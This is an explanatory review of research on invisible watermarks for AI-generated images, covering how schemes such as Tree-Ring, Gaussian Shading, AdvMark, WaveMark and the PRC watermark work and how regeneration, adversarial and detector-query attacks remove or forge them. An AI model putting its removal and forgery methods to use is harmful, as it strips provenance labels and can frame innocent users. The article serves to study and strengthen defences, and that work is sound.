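# How watermark designers have responded to removal attacks on AI-generated images

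## What did removal attacks show, and what must a defence now resist?

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image that people cannot see but a computer program can read. Companies that run image generators use watermarks to label their output as AI-generated, so that a website or newsroom can later check where a picture came from. Unlike a label in the file's metadata, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot, a watermark is part of the picture and is copied with it. Researchers had worked on watermarks since the 1990s, mostly to protect copyright. In 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged to put them into AI-generated images. That same year, two research groups showed that they could remove many existing watermarks without visibly damaging the images.

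### How a mark is written and read

Most current watermarks use two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and a message, which is a string of bits, and adds a faint pattern to the pixels. The decoder takes an image and returns one number per bit, and the sign of that number gives the bit. Designers train the two networks together, usually following HiDDeN, a 2018 system. During training, they randomly crop, compress or otherwise damage the encoder's output before passing it to the decoder, so the decoder learns to read damaged copies. A stronger pattern is easier to read but also easier to see, and a longer message makes the pattern harder both to read and to hide.

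A watermark of this kind is called post-hoc because an encoder adds it after the generator has finished the image. This method works with any generator, which is why Google chose it for the system that *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Noise-based watermarks enter much earlier, at the point where a diffusion model begins. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to real images in many small steps and having the model estimate the noise. At step *t* the noised image is

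x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. To make a new picture, the program starts at the far end, with an array of pure noise. It estimates the noise in the array, works out from the formula what clean image that estimate implies, and mixes back slightly less noise than before. After enough rounds a picture remains. Many models, Stable Diffusion among them, do all this in a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a further network turns into pixels at the end.

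A common sampling method called DDIM adds no randomness after the starting noise, so for a given prompt that noise determines the picture. The process is also roughly reversible. Neighbouring steps change the array by nearly the same amount, so one can apply the model's noise estimates in reverse to estimate the starting noise from a finished picture, which is called inversion. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* that this estimate is good enough to use even without the prompt.

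Tree-Ring was the first noise-based watermark. It writes a pattern of concentric rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. Rotating an image rotates its transform, but a ring looks the same after rotation, so the pattern should survive. To check an image, the detector inverts it to recover the starting noise and measures how far that noise is from the expected rings. The generator makes a different picture from the one it would have made from unmarked noise, and nothing is added to the finished picture. Tree-Ring records only that a mark is present, while *Gaussian Shading* (2024) puts a string of bits into the noise and reads it back by counting matches, much as post-hoc schemes do.

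*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method that fits neither description. It retrains the network that turns latents into pixels, so that every image the model generates already contains the same message. The paper's account of how to read the message is convenient to follow because the arithmetic is simple.

### How a detector decides

Suppose the message has 48 bits. The detector reads 48 bits from an image and counts how many agree with the message it expects. In an unmarked image each bit should agree with probability 1/2, like a coin toss, so about 24 will match by accident. The designer picks a threshold high enough that accident almost never reaches it. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, the false positive rate is

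[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

or about 3 unmarked images in 10 million. Requiring only 40 matches would raise the rate to about 1.7 in a million. A designer who will accept no more than one false alarm per million images therefore has to ask for 41, and this is the threshold that Fernandez and colleagues used.

The same calculation sets a fairly low bar for an attacker. The detector flags an image only if at least 41 of the 48 bits match, or 85% bit accuracy, so eight wrong bits, which leave 40 matches, are enough for the image to pass as unmarked. The attacker doesn't have to erase the message, which would mean reducing the matches to 24. A scheme that still reads 80% of its bits after an attack may look impressive in a results table, but at this threshold the detector would miss the image.

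The detection threshold depends on the false positive rate and on what the watermark is used for. To trace an image to one of 1,000 users, the detector has to compare it with 1,000 messages, each of which might match by chance. Fernandez and colleagues therefore raise the threshold to 44 matching bits, so five wrong bits are enough to prevent a match. A 32-bit watermark tested at a false positive rate of 1% needs only 23 matching bits, so an attacker has to flip ten. Removal rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both use equally strict detectors.

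The coin-toss assumption is doubtful. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's bits on unmarked images were biased and correlated, so they added a correction step. Gowal and colleagues assume nothing about the bits and set the threshold by running the detector on many images whose status they know. The figure of 3 in 10 million is best read as a design target to be checked against real images.

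### Four tests

Removal can range from a careless crop to a deliberate attack by someone with a copy of the decoder. The benchmark *WAVES* (2024) sorts attacks into distortions, regeneration and adversarial attacks. An attacker's access to the detector should be a separate category, since it depends on how a company runs its service as well as on the watermark.

Ordinary edits, such as compression, cropping, rotation, blur and changes of brightness, are the mildest test of a watermark. The person making them has the marked image and everyday software, and may not know that a mark exists. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) distinguishes practical marks, which survive these edits, from secure ones, which survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Some ordinary edits are still hard to survive, and rotations by unusual angles defeat many marks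 that withstand the other edits well.

In a regeneration attack, a generative model rebuilds the picture as a new image with the same content. The attacker needs only the marked image and a suitable model, which anyone can download, and works without the key, access to the detector or knowledge of which watermark is in use. JPEG compression can do only limited harm to a watermark, but as Bistroń and Piotrowski point out, regeneration gets stronger whenever generative models improve, with no extra effort from the attacker.

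An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image, computed to mislead the watermark decoder. To compute that change, the attacker needs the decoder or a substitute for it. The decoder itself, with all its parameters, works best. Without it, the attacker may be able to train a substitute network on marked and unmarked images, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the decoder. This requires a collection of marked images, which the attacker may be able to download from the internet.

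An attacker with access to the real detector can submit images and learn from the results which changes are working. The number of queries allowed makes a great difference. Without altering the watermark, an operator can cap queries, restrict the detector to trusted partners or keep it entirely private, but then fewer people can check images.

In any of the four types of attack, the attacker may or may not know how the watermark works. One who does can adapt the attack to that scheme, and a watermark that withstands a generic attack may well fail against an adaptive one of the same type.

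### What the attackers achieved

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that regeneration can defeat any detector whatever, including detectors nobody has invented yet, provided that the mark is small. "Small" has an exact meaning here. Take the change that the watermark makes to each pixel value, square it, add up the squares and take the root; the result, the ℓ2 distance, must not exceed some limit Δ. If the attacker adds noise of strength σ before rebuilding the image, a detector with false positive rate ε₁ must miss at least this share of the marked images:

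Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and L measures how much the attacker's representation of the image stretches or shrinks the mark (L is 1 if the attacker works directly on pixels). If σ equals LΔ and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector misses at least 91% of marked images.

The condition on size matters most, because a larger mark calls for more noise, which makes the rebuilt picture resemble the original less. For a mark that changes the whole composition, as Tree-Ring does, Δ is so large that the formula gives the attacker almost no guarantee. A broader impossibility theorem sets no limit on the size of the mark, but makes other assumptions about the attacker. The experiments matched the theory. Regeneration removed over 99% of the marks from three post-hoc schemes, with the detectors set at the lenient 1% rate. StegaStamp, a fourth scheme, which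 visibly blurs its images, failed only under heavy noise, and Tree-Ring resisted the attack. Zhao and colleagues concluded that research and industry should move to marks like Tree-Ring's.

Within months, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) challenged that advice in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*. They first proved a related limit for small marks. After regeneration, the miss rate and the false alarm rate cannot both be low, because their sum has a floor that rises as the mark gets fainter. This bound is also uninformative for large marks, so they tested those with an adversarial attack that used a stand-in network and had no access to the detector. The attack cut Tree-Ring's AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked image above a random unmarked one, to 0.14 while changing no pixel value by more than 2 parts in 255. Guessing gives 0.5, so at 0.14 the detector usually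 scored attacked images as less marked than images with no mark. StegaStamp's AUROC fell to the level of guessing only at 12 parts in 255, a change that people may be able to see.

So Tree-Ring, which had survived regeneration best, was the easier of the two schemes to break by other means. The regeneration experiments used only 100 images per scheme, but Tree-Ring's failure was not marginal. It also showed that nobody had been testing whether an ordinary classifier could learn to tell marked images from unmarked ones. If one can, an attacker can use that classifier to guide the attack, however large the mark is.

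The press treated the findings as a judgement on watermarking as a whole. "We broke all of them," Soheil Feizi, one of Saberi's co-authors, told Wired in *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* (2023), an article reposted by the research institute TRAILS. Saberi and colleagues were more measured in the paper, where they called the design of a robust watermark "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". They asked for marks that are large enough, hard to classify, and resistant to forgery by noise copied from other marked images.

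A public contest then tested watermarks against a much larger group of attackers. "Erasing the Invisible", held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025). In one track the contestants knew which watermarking method had been used on each image, and in the other they did not. The top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of images on average while keeping image quality high. The winners reported 95.7% in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025). Secrecy about the method evidently gave little protection. However, the contestants got real-time feedback on their entries, which an attacker facing a private detector would not have.

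### What counts as survival

By September 2026 the field had a much larger benchmark, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. No watermark resisted every attack. Such a benchmark is good at exposing failures but provides much weaker evidence of security, because it applies the same attacks to every watermark, while a determined attacker would study one watermark and build an attack for it. Designers' own tests have a similar weakness, since designers tend to test against the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence.

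The standard from here on is therefore stricter. A defence counts as having survived only if outsiders have attacked it adaptively, under its stated assumptions, and failed. Using the stated assumptions avoids judging designers unfairly. Wen and colleagues, for instance, designed Tree-Ring to withstand common image manipulations, so an adversarial attack on it does not refute their claim, though it does rule the scheme out for anyone who needs stronger protection. If a defence is claimed to withstand attackers with detector access, outsiders with that access must have tried to break it. A defence that no outsider has attacked is untested and does not count as having survived.

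## Do retrained and noise-based watermarks survive attacks they were not built for?

Designers already trained their decoders on cropped and compressed images, so they first responded to removal attacks by adding attacked images to the training, a method called adversarial training. Its usual form, joint training, adjusts both the encoder and the decoder whenever the decoder misreads an attacked image.

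### Moving the image instead of the boundary

The decoder in effect divides the space of all images into regions, one for each message, and an adversarial attack pushes a marked image over the nearest boundary. Joint training moves the boundary so that the attacked image is back in the correct region, but this can leave other, unattacked images in the wrong one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, observed this in MBRS, a post-hoc scheme from 2021. After joint training on several kinds of attack, its decoder read only about 94% of the bits in unattacked images.

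AdvMark starts from MBRS and has two stages. Stage 1 mainly trains the encoder. For each marked image, it computes an attacked version, changing each pixel value by at most 20 on a 0–255 scale, and then spends ten rounds teaching the encoder to produce images that survive the attack. The decoder is updated once, and only if it still reads fewer than 95% of the bits. The encoder learns to place images far enough from the decoder's decision boundary that a small change can't move them across it.

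Stage 2 adjusts the pixels of each marked image directly, without training a network, until the decoder can read the message after four ordinary edits and after regeneration. To avoid undoing stage 1, it also penalises any drift from the stage 1 image. If that image tolerates every change smaller than α, and stage 2 moves it by at most δ, the final image must tolerate every change smaller than α − δ. Chen and colleagues put α at 0.012 and δ at 0.007, which leaves 0.005. The reasoning is sound, but α is measured rather than proved, so the result is weaker than a certified radius.

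### How far AdvMark's numbers go

On COCO, a standard photo dataset, AdvMark reached a bit accuracy of 0.98 against an attacker with a full copy of the decoder. The next best scheme, jointly trained MBRS, reached 0.82. After regeneration, AdvMark scored 0.87, compared with 0.74 for VINE, a 2025 scheme that builds its encoder on a pretrained diffusion model. AdvMark didn't get these results by making the mark stronger. MBRS at double strength did worse on both tests and damaged its images far more.

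VINE was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Chen and colleagues retrained most of the other watermarks on the same attacks but left VINE as it was. VINE's designers wanted it to survive AI image editing, and had trained it on blur as a substitute that takes less compute and does similar damage to an image's frequencies. VINE still did better under regeneration than every retrained watermark.

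The most informative test removed each stage of AdvMark in turn. Without stage 1, accuracy against the attacker who has the decoder fell from 0.98 to 0.50, the same as guessing. Without stage 2, accuracy after regeneration fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Each stage protects against the attacks it was designed for and does almost nothing against the others, so there is little reason to expect either to help against a new kind of attack.

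AdvMark's accuracy also stayed at 0.87 against a regeneration model that Chen and colleagues list as unknown, meaning it was not used in training. However, that model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the version 1.4 used in stage 2. Bistroń and Piotrowski criticise this practice across the field, where designers train on one width of blur, test on another and describe the system as generalising. AdvMark's accuracy fell to 0.83 in a more demanding test that applied all four familiar edits to the same image.

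AdvMark and MBRS both recovered every bit when an attacker used a substitute decoder trained for the attack. But the substitute's accuracy on AdvMark's images was only 0.65 in validation, and a better one might do more harm. An attacker with access to the detector succeeded every time. No training could have prevented this, because the attack returns only images that the detector has already failed to recognise. However, removing AdvMark's watermark this way caused a large loss of image quality.

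A bit accuracy of 0.87 leaves little margin for detection in the 48-bit version of AdvMark. An average of 41.8 bits match, and a false positive rate of one in a million requires 41. If the errors were independent, about 28% of regenerated images would still fall below that threshold. The headline results appear to come from the 30-bit version, which averages 26 matches when detection requires 28. The 100-bit version for larger images is the better choice for deployment, because it averages 93 matches and detection requires only 74.

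### Harder edits and easier forgery

*Compositional Adversarial Training for Robust Visual Watermarking* (Satheesh, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness in ordinary training. Random edits are mostly easy, so the decoder rarely trains on the difficult combinations that defeat it. The method adds a third network that picks, for each marked image, the edit or sequence of two edits that will harm the decoder's performance most. Training also rewards this network for varying its choices. When Satheesh and colleagues removed that reward and trained on pairs of edits, the decoder finished with 50% accuracy.

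PixelSeal, a 128-bit scheme, gained the most against single edits. Its usable capacity, the number of bits it can reliably carry through an edit, rose from 56 to 92. With pairs of edits, it rose less, from 99 to 108. Satheesh and colleagues stopped at two because three edits in a row ruined the picture unless they were very weak. They left longer chains and changes to an image's content for future work, and their attacking network chose only from edits such as compression, blur, resizing and rotation. Compositional Adversarial Training therefore prepares watermarks well for careless handling, but these tests don't show whether it helps against regeneration or adversarial attacks.

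Training for robustness can also make a watermark easier to forge. A forger puts someone else's mark on a picture they never made, which could get an innocent user blamed for a harmful image or a genuine photograph dismissed as AI-generated. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who had only one marked image and did not know its message. The attacker could estimate the faint pattern the encoder had added, and adding that pattern to an unrelated picture was often enough to make it pass as marked.

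Forging a watermark by transferring its pattern to another picture worked better on watermarks trained for robustness. In that training, the encoder learns to put more of the message into the pattern, and the decoder learns to read the message from damaged images, so it can also read the message when the pattern is on a different picture. Zhang and colleagues found the problem both in schemes trained on simulated attacks and in schemes with a certified radius. The correlation between how similar two messages are and how similar their patterns are rose only from 0.95 to 0.96 or 0.97, but the decoder read forged messages much more accurately. Their remedy adds a training penalty for any message information left in the pattern, and in their own tests it reduced forgery without weakening the watermark. The conflict between robustness and resistance to forgery may therefore come from how designers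 train for robustness, not from robustness itself.

The large WARP benchmark did not include AdvMark or VINE, but it provides independent evidence on retraining in general. Abud and colleagues found that the strongest post-hoc schemes had all been trained for robustness, but regeneration still damaged them more than any other attack. Most neural post-hoc schemes also lost their original message when someone used the same encoder to watermark the image again. Noise-based schemes, including Gaussian Shading, withstood regeneration clearly better than the post-hoc schemes.

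### Marks in the starting noise

RingID (2024) keeps the rings that Tree-Ring hides in the starting noise but gives each one a strong constant value, either positive or negative. It was designed mainly to tell many keys apart, so that a company could trace an image to one of many users, and only secondarily to resist deliberate removal. The strong rings are easy to detect but may reduce image quality. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) ranked RingID's images worst among the schemes it compared, particularly for how well they matched their prompts. Abud and colleagues measured almost no loss of quality, so the effect may depend on the settings.

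Gaussian Shading (2024) changed the method more thoroughly. In its standard form the starting noise is an array of 16,384 numbers, and the message has 256 bits. The program first copies the message 64 times, which gives exactly one bit per number. It then encrypts the whole string with a stream cipher, a standard tool that makes any string look like a run of coin tosses. Finally, each encrypted bit *b* chooses the half of the bell curve from which the program draws the corresponding noise value:

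z = Φ⁻¹( (b + u) / 2 )

Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The value is negative if b is 0 and positive if b is 1. Because the encrypted bits behave like fair coin tosses, the two halves together form an ordinary bell curve, so the diffusion model receives noise that looks normal.

To read the message, the detector inverts the picture, takes the sign of each number, decrypts the result and uses the majority value among the 64 copies of each bit. This method tolerates a lot of damage. If an edit flips 35% of the copies at random, an average of 22 copies of each bit will flip, but the detector misreads a bit only if about half of them do. That happens between 0.5% and 1% of the time, depending on how ties are resolved, so the detector gets about two bits wrong in the whole message. With 45% of copies flipped, roughly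 a fifth of the bits would be wrong.

*Gaussian Shading* reports an average detection rate above 99% in the designers' own tests on nine kinds of ordinary edit, against about 90% for Tree-Ring, with false alarms held to one in a million. The designers also tested an attacker who had their exact model and flipped part of the recovered noise at random. The message stayed readable until the attacker had flipped about 40% of the values. They argued that beyond that point the picture had changed too much to be the one they wanted to protect.

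That argument holds for random flips, but an attacker who can choose which values to disturb will need to disturb fewer of them to change the result of the vote. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) describes such an attack on a related scheme and notes that it can be adapted to Gaussian Shading.

### What "performance-lossless" promises

Gaussian Shading's designers call it "performance-lossless". They prove that any efficient program that could tell marked pictures from ordinary ones could also tell the cipher's output from true randomness, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. So the mark can't make the pictures worse in any way that an efficient test could detect. But the proof doesn't cover changes made to a finished picture, and even a perfectly hidden mark can be easy to destroy.

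The guarantee also depends on how the operator runs the cipher, which needs a fresh random starting value for every image. The detector would then have to search for the right value. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) explains that operators often avoid this search by reusing a small set of values or a single one. Someone who collects enough marked pictures can then learn to recognise them. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), Gaussian Shading's designers had themselves found that an ordinary image classifier separated marked pictures from clean ones when the key and message were fixed. Saberi and colleagues had used this kind of classifier to guide their attack on Tree-Ring.

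The Gaussian Shading paper also acknowledges that its watermark can be forged. An attacker with the model can recover the noise from an innocent user's picture and use it to generate something harmful, which the detector will attribute to that user. SEAL, a content-aware scheme from 2025, addresses this by tying the starting noise to what the picture shows. Its detector checks that the noise and the content agree, so noise copied into a picture of something else should fail, and a mismatch in one area can show where someone has tampered with the image. SEAL is mainly a defence against forgery, and if an attack destroys the mark, the detector has nothing left to check.

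### UnMarker, MarkNull and a reply

UnMarker, an attack that Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published in 2025, cut detection of the best semantic scheme they tested to 43%. *MarkNull* (2026) repeated the attack on other schemes. It reduced Tree-Ring to 46%, but over 99% of Gaussian Shading's bits were still correct. So for about a year, Gaussian Shading could look like the noise-based design that worked.

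The attack in *MarkNull* reduced Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 41.55% and Tree-Ring's detection rate to 43%. It used an older public model in place of the one that had generated the images. It also preserved image quality better than any rival attack, according to the paper's own composite score. This weakens the argument that removing a watermark ruins the image.

Two details make this result less severe. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the attack inverted part of the message instead of erasing it, so a detector that also looked for inverted messages might recover something. A faster version of the attack, which takes half a second per image, left Gaussian Shading at 70% accuracy. With the usual 256-bit message, about 65% is enough for detection at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, so an image with average accuracy would still be detected.

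In October, a team that includes some of MarkNull's authors replied with *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Gaussian Shading stores bits in the signs of values drawn from a bell curve, and many of those values lie so close to zero that a small error changes the sign. WaveMark breaks the starting noise into coarse and fine detail and stores each copy of a bit in a group of four numbers. Along a secret direction, it sets the group's value to 0 for one bit and to √5, positive or negative, for the other. The detector compares the size of the recovered value with √5/2, so an error smaller than about 1.1 can't change the reading. WaveMark shrinks the rest of each group to compensate, which keeps the average squared length at 5/2 + 3/2 = 4, the same as for ordinary noise.

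Cao and colleagues ran the same attacks on 100 images per scheme. The table gives the percentage of bits that each detector still read correctly.

| Attack | VINE | Gaussian Shading | WaveMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 97.54 | 99.83 | 98.65 |
| CtrlRegen+ (regeneration) | 71.06 | 93.35 | 79.47 |
| NFPA (regeneration) | 50.88 | 51.16 | 54.18 |
| MarkNull | 61.36 | 36.49 | 88.66 |
| MarkNull, fast version | 57.16 | 74.74 | 88.06 |

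WaveMark does far better than the other schemes under MarkNull, the attack its designers knew best, but worse than Gaussian Shading under CtrlRegen+. After CtrlRegen+, the detector still recovers an average of 79.47% of WaveMark's bits. This passes the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, 46 of 64 bits, which allows about three false alarms in 10,000 images. To limit false alarms to one in a million, the detector would need 51 bits, and the average image would just miss. NFPA defeats all three schemes, although it changes the images so much that many attackers would have no use for the result. Neither the MarkNull paper nor the one by Cao and colleagues tests RingID.

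WaveMark's wider margin also means losing the proof that made Gaussian Shading attractive, because values that can only be 0 or ±√5 don't follow a bell curve. If a user's key and message stay the same from picture to picture, a classifier might learn to spot the mark, and an attacker could try to build on that. WaveMark scored 88.66% against MarkNull, an earlier attack that was designed without knowledge of WaveMark and didn't use this possible weakness.

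No outsider is known to have attacked WaveMark, AdvMark or Compositional Adversarial Training adaptively, so for now all three count as untested against adaptive attacks. AdvMark's designers have already found a starting point for one. When they followed an adversarial attack with regeneration, accuracy fell to 0.81, or about 24 of 30 bits, though neither step had been adapted to the other.

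## Can a watermark be proved resistant to removal?

A proof, unlike a test, can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only those that fit its assumptions. Watermark designers have tried two kinds of proof. One kind establishes a certified radius. If an attacker changes the image by less than this radius, detection can't fail, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. The other kind uses cryptography and allows much larger changes, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key.

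### A guarantee for small changes

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first certified radius for an image watermark. It used randomized smoothing, a technique developed for image classifiers. The detector makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the ordinary decoder on all of them. In regression smoothing, the version that worked best, it then calculates the bit accuracy of each copy and takes the median. Another version votes on each bit separately, so it does not account for the tendency of bits to fail together.

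Suppose an attacker changes the image by less than R (the ℓ2 distance defined earlier), and the noise has standard deviation σ. The median bit accuracy can't fall below

the largest y for which Pr[ BA(x + ε) ≤ y ] ≤ Φ(−R/σ)

where x is the image before the attack, ε is the noise, BA is the decoder's bit accuracy on a noisy copy, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

If R equals σ, the right-hand side is about 16%. Jiang and colleagues used a 30-bit message and required 25 matching bits, so a noisy copy fails if it has fewer than 25 matches. If no more than about 16% of an image's noisy copies fail, no change smaller than σ can remove the mark. Such a change shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but it still overlaps enough with the original distribution to keep the share of failed copies below 50%, so the median still passes. For a radius of 3σ, no more than about 0.13% of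 the copies may fail. A corresponding upper bound guarantees that small changes can't make an unmarked image pass as marked.

More noise allows a larger certified radius, but too much noise makes the decoder misread the message. Jiang and colleagues trained their encoder and decoder on noisy images to reduce these errors, and used a σ of 0.1. They decoded 10,000 copies of each image and required 99.9% confidence in the result. With these settings, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.32, because even 10,000 correct readings can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.07%, which corresponds to a radius of 3.2σ.

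A radius of 0.32 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size in the 128 × 128 images that Jiang and colleagues used averages about 0.4 of a grey level out of 255. The adversarial attack that broke Tree-Ring changed pixels by up to 2 grey levels, and regeneration changes them far more. The certificate doesn't cover changes this large, so these attacks don't disprove it.

Smoothing did help beyond the certified radius. After heavy JPEG compression, the ordinary decoder missed a quarter of the marked images, while the smoothed one missed almost none. An attacker with detector access could still remove the mark every time, but had to change the image more for the same number of queries. Jiang and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to the smoothing. Once the changes were large enough to do damage, the smoothed detector missed fewer images than the ordinary one. These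 tests used 100 noisy copies per image instead of 10,000 to save computing time, which would also be a problem for a busy service.

Smoothing can also protect a watermark in a model's weights. *Cert-LAS* (2026) applies smoothing to text-to-image models so that owners can prove a model is theirs, which is a different problem from marking the images it makes.

### A mark that nobody can detect without the key

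Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) used cryptography to design the PRC watermark in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. It is noise-based, like Gaussian Shading, but doesn't need a separate random starting value that the detector must later find. It uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code (PRC), which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The code turns the same message into a different string of bits, or codeword, each time. The codewords look random to anyone without the key, but a detector that has it can recognise them even after many bits have changed.

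To make an image, the program draws ordinary Gaussian noise y and a codeword c, written as a string of +1s and −1s. It sets each value of the starting latent to

z_i = c_i · |y_i|

so the size comes from the noise and the sign from the code. As with Gaussian Shading, the latent looks like ordinary noise as long as the bits look random.

The key is a secret list of checks, each covering three positions in the codeword. In a perfect codeword, the three bits in every check would add up to an even number. The encoder deliberately flips some bits, since linear algebra would otherwise expose the pattern. The detector inverts the image, reads the signs and counts how many checks hold. If a share e of the bits is wrong, a check holds with probability

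(1 + (1 − 2e)³) / 2

If 30% of the bits are wrong, each check holds with a probability of 53.2%, compared with 50% for an unmarked image. The difference is tiny for one check, but a latent of this size allows about 15,000 checks. About 7,980 of them would hold for a watermarked image and about 7,500 for an unmarked one, and chance alone rarely moves the count by more than 200.

Gunn and colleagues proved that if the code is secure, no efficient program without the key can tell marked images from ordinary ones, however many it is given. This rules out the kind of classifier that Saberi and colleagues used to guide their attack on Tree-Ring. Gunn and colleagues trained such a classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The same kind of classifier learned to recognise every other watermark they tried.

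They also proved a limit on false alarms that relies on the key being random, without assuming that an unmarked image's bits are. Any image made without knowledge of the key has at most the chosen probability of setting off the detector. In their robustness tests, none of ten kinds of attack brought detection below 99% without clearly harming image quality. Heavy JPEG compression reduced it to 94% but left the images visibly blurred.

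The proof requires the code to be secure, but Gunn and colleagues used parameters outside the range that the proof covers, and warned that their scheme "should not be used for undetectability-critical applications". In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later estimated that an attacker with the encoding key, which some versions of the code make public, could detect the mark with fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations and defeat the error correction with fewer than 2⁶⁰. Cryptographers usually aim for attacks to require 2¹²⁸ operations. An operator who keeps the encoding key private avoids these attacks in the form that Wang and colleagues describe.

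### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* showed in 2025 that even a perfectly secure code would not have made the PRC watermark hard to remove. As in Gaussian Shading, the detector reads each bit from the sign of a latent value. An attacker who inverts a marked image can therefore see how close each value is to zero, the detector's decision boundary, without knowing anything about the codeword.

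Random noise makes a useful baseline for measuring how much this helps the attacker. In a latent of d values, noise of length L flips on average this share of the signs:

(1/π) · arctan( L / √d )

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, d is 16,384 and √d is 128, so random noise of length 2 flips about 0.5% of the signs. A targeted change of the same length flipped 4.9%. Random noise would have to be about ten times as long to flip that many. Lee and colleagues report an advantage of up to fifteen times, but it is about ten by both the formula and their own table.

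They then tested the attack on real images, 100 for each setting, with an attacker who had the model but not the prompts. A targeted change of length 8 removed the mark from 31% of the images, while random noise of the same length removed it from 3%. At length 12, the figures were 43% and 14%. Most marks survived the targeted changes, but undetectability did not protect the rest. At length 8, the attacked images still looked much like the originals.

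Lee and colleagues responded by hiding the boundary with a secret rotation. The program rotates the 16,384-dimensional latent before generating an image, and the detector undoes the rotation before reading the signs. Rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so image quality doesn't suffer. Each sign now depends on a secret combination of all the latent values, so the attacker no longer knows which changes lead towards the boundary.

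They proved that this means an efficient attacker with even a large collection of marked images does no better than one who adds random noise of the same length. The proof requires a detector that accepts every latent within a fixed number of sign flips of the codeword, which excludes detectors with a hidden backdoor. It also assumes that the attacker has no access to the detector, and Lee and colleagues already suspected that the detector's outputs might leak the rotation.

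De Zhang Lee and Ee-Chien Chang, two of the same researchers, confirmed this in October 2026 in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. "Batched" means that the attacker can send many queries but has to choose them all in advance. Their attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 used d² queries, or about 268 million, and took 23 hours on five GPUs. The average similarity between the estimated and true directions of the rotation ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated. A perfect match would score 1 and a random guess about 0.008.

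These queries must have been latents passed straight to the detector, because the running time allows about 1.5 milliseconds of GPU time per query and generating a single image took 2.5 seconds. Generating 268 million images at that speed would take one GPU about 21 years. An online service that accepts only images would therefore be much harder to attack than the detector in the experiment. However, the rotation is permanent, so an attacker has to recover it only once, and someone with a leaked copy of the detector could pass latents straight to it.

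### A fresh rotation for each image

Lee and Chang kept a long-term rotation for the whole latent and added a second rotation, new for each image, for half of it.

To make an image, the program picks a random number r and encodes it with the PRC in the signs of the latent's first half. The same r determines the fresh rotation and, together with another key, the signs of the second half. The program applies the fresh rotation to the second half and then the long-term rotation to the whole latent. The detector undoes the long-term rotation, reads r from the first half, rebuilds and undoes the fresh rotation, and checks the signs in the second half. It reports a mark only if both halves pass.

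An attacker could still learn about the long-term rotation by finding changes that make the first half fail while the second half passes. Lee and Chang prevent this by making the second half less tolerant of errors. In their tests with a 512-bit message, the first half remained readable with up to 31% of its signs wrong and the second with up to 26%. An attacker who doesn't know the rotations spreads errors almost evenly across the two halves, so the second half fails first and the detector's answers depend on a rotation that applies to only one image. The proof requires a gap between the two limits of more than √(ln d · ln ln d / d), about 3.7 percentage points here, and the actual gap was 5.

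The resulting theorem is that no efficient attacker with batched detector access removes the mark noticeably more often than random noise with a budget √2 times as large, where the budget is the length of the change to the latent. The factor of √2 arises because an attacker might learn which directions belong to which half and concentrate the whole change in one half. Random noise divides its energy equally between the halves, so it must be √2 times as long to change that half by the same amount.

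For example, a latent of 16,384 values has a length of about 128. Noise of length 30 flips about 7% of the signs, and noise √2 times as long flips about 10%. Under the theorem, an attacker with a budget of 30 can therefore succeed no more often than noise that flips about 10% of the signs.

Lee and Chang tested a budget of 30 on 100 images. With a single-bit mark, which records only that the image is marked, random noise and the targeted attack from 2025 each succeeded on 8 images. With a 512-bit message, random noise succeeded on 17 and the targeted attack on 19. These success rates seem high for so few flipped signs, since the second half tolerates 26%. The likely reason is that imperfect inversion had already introduced errors before the attack.

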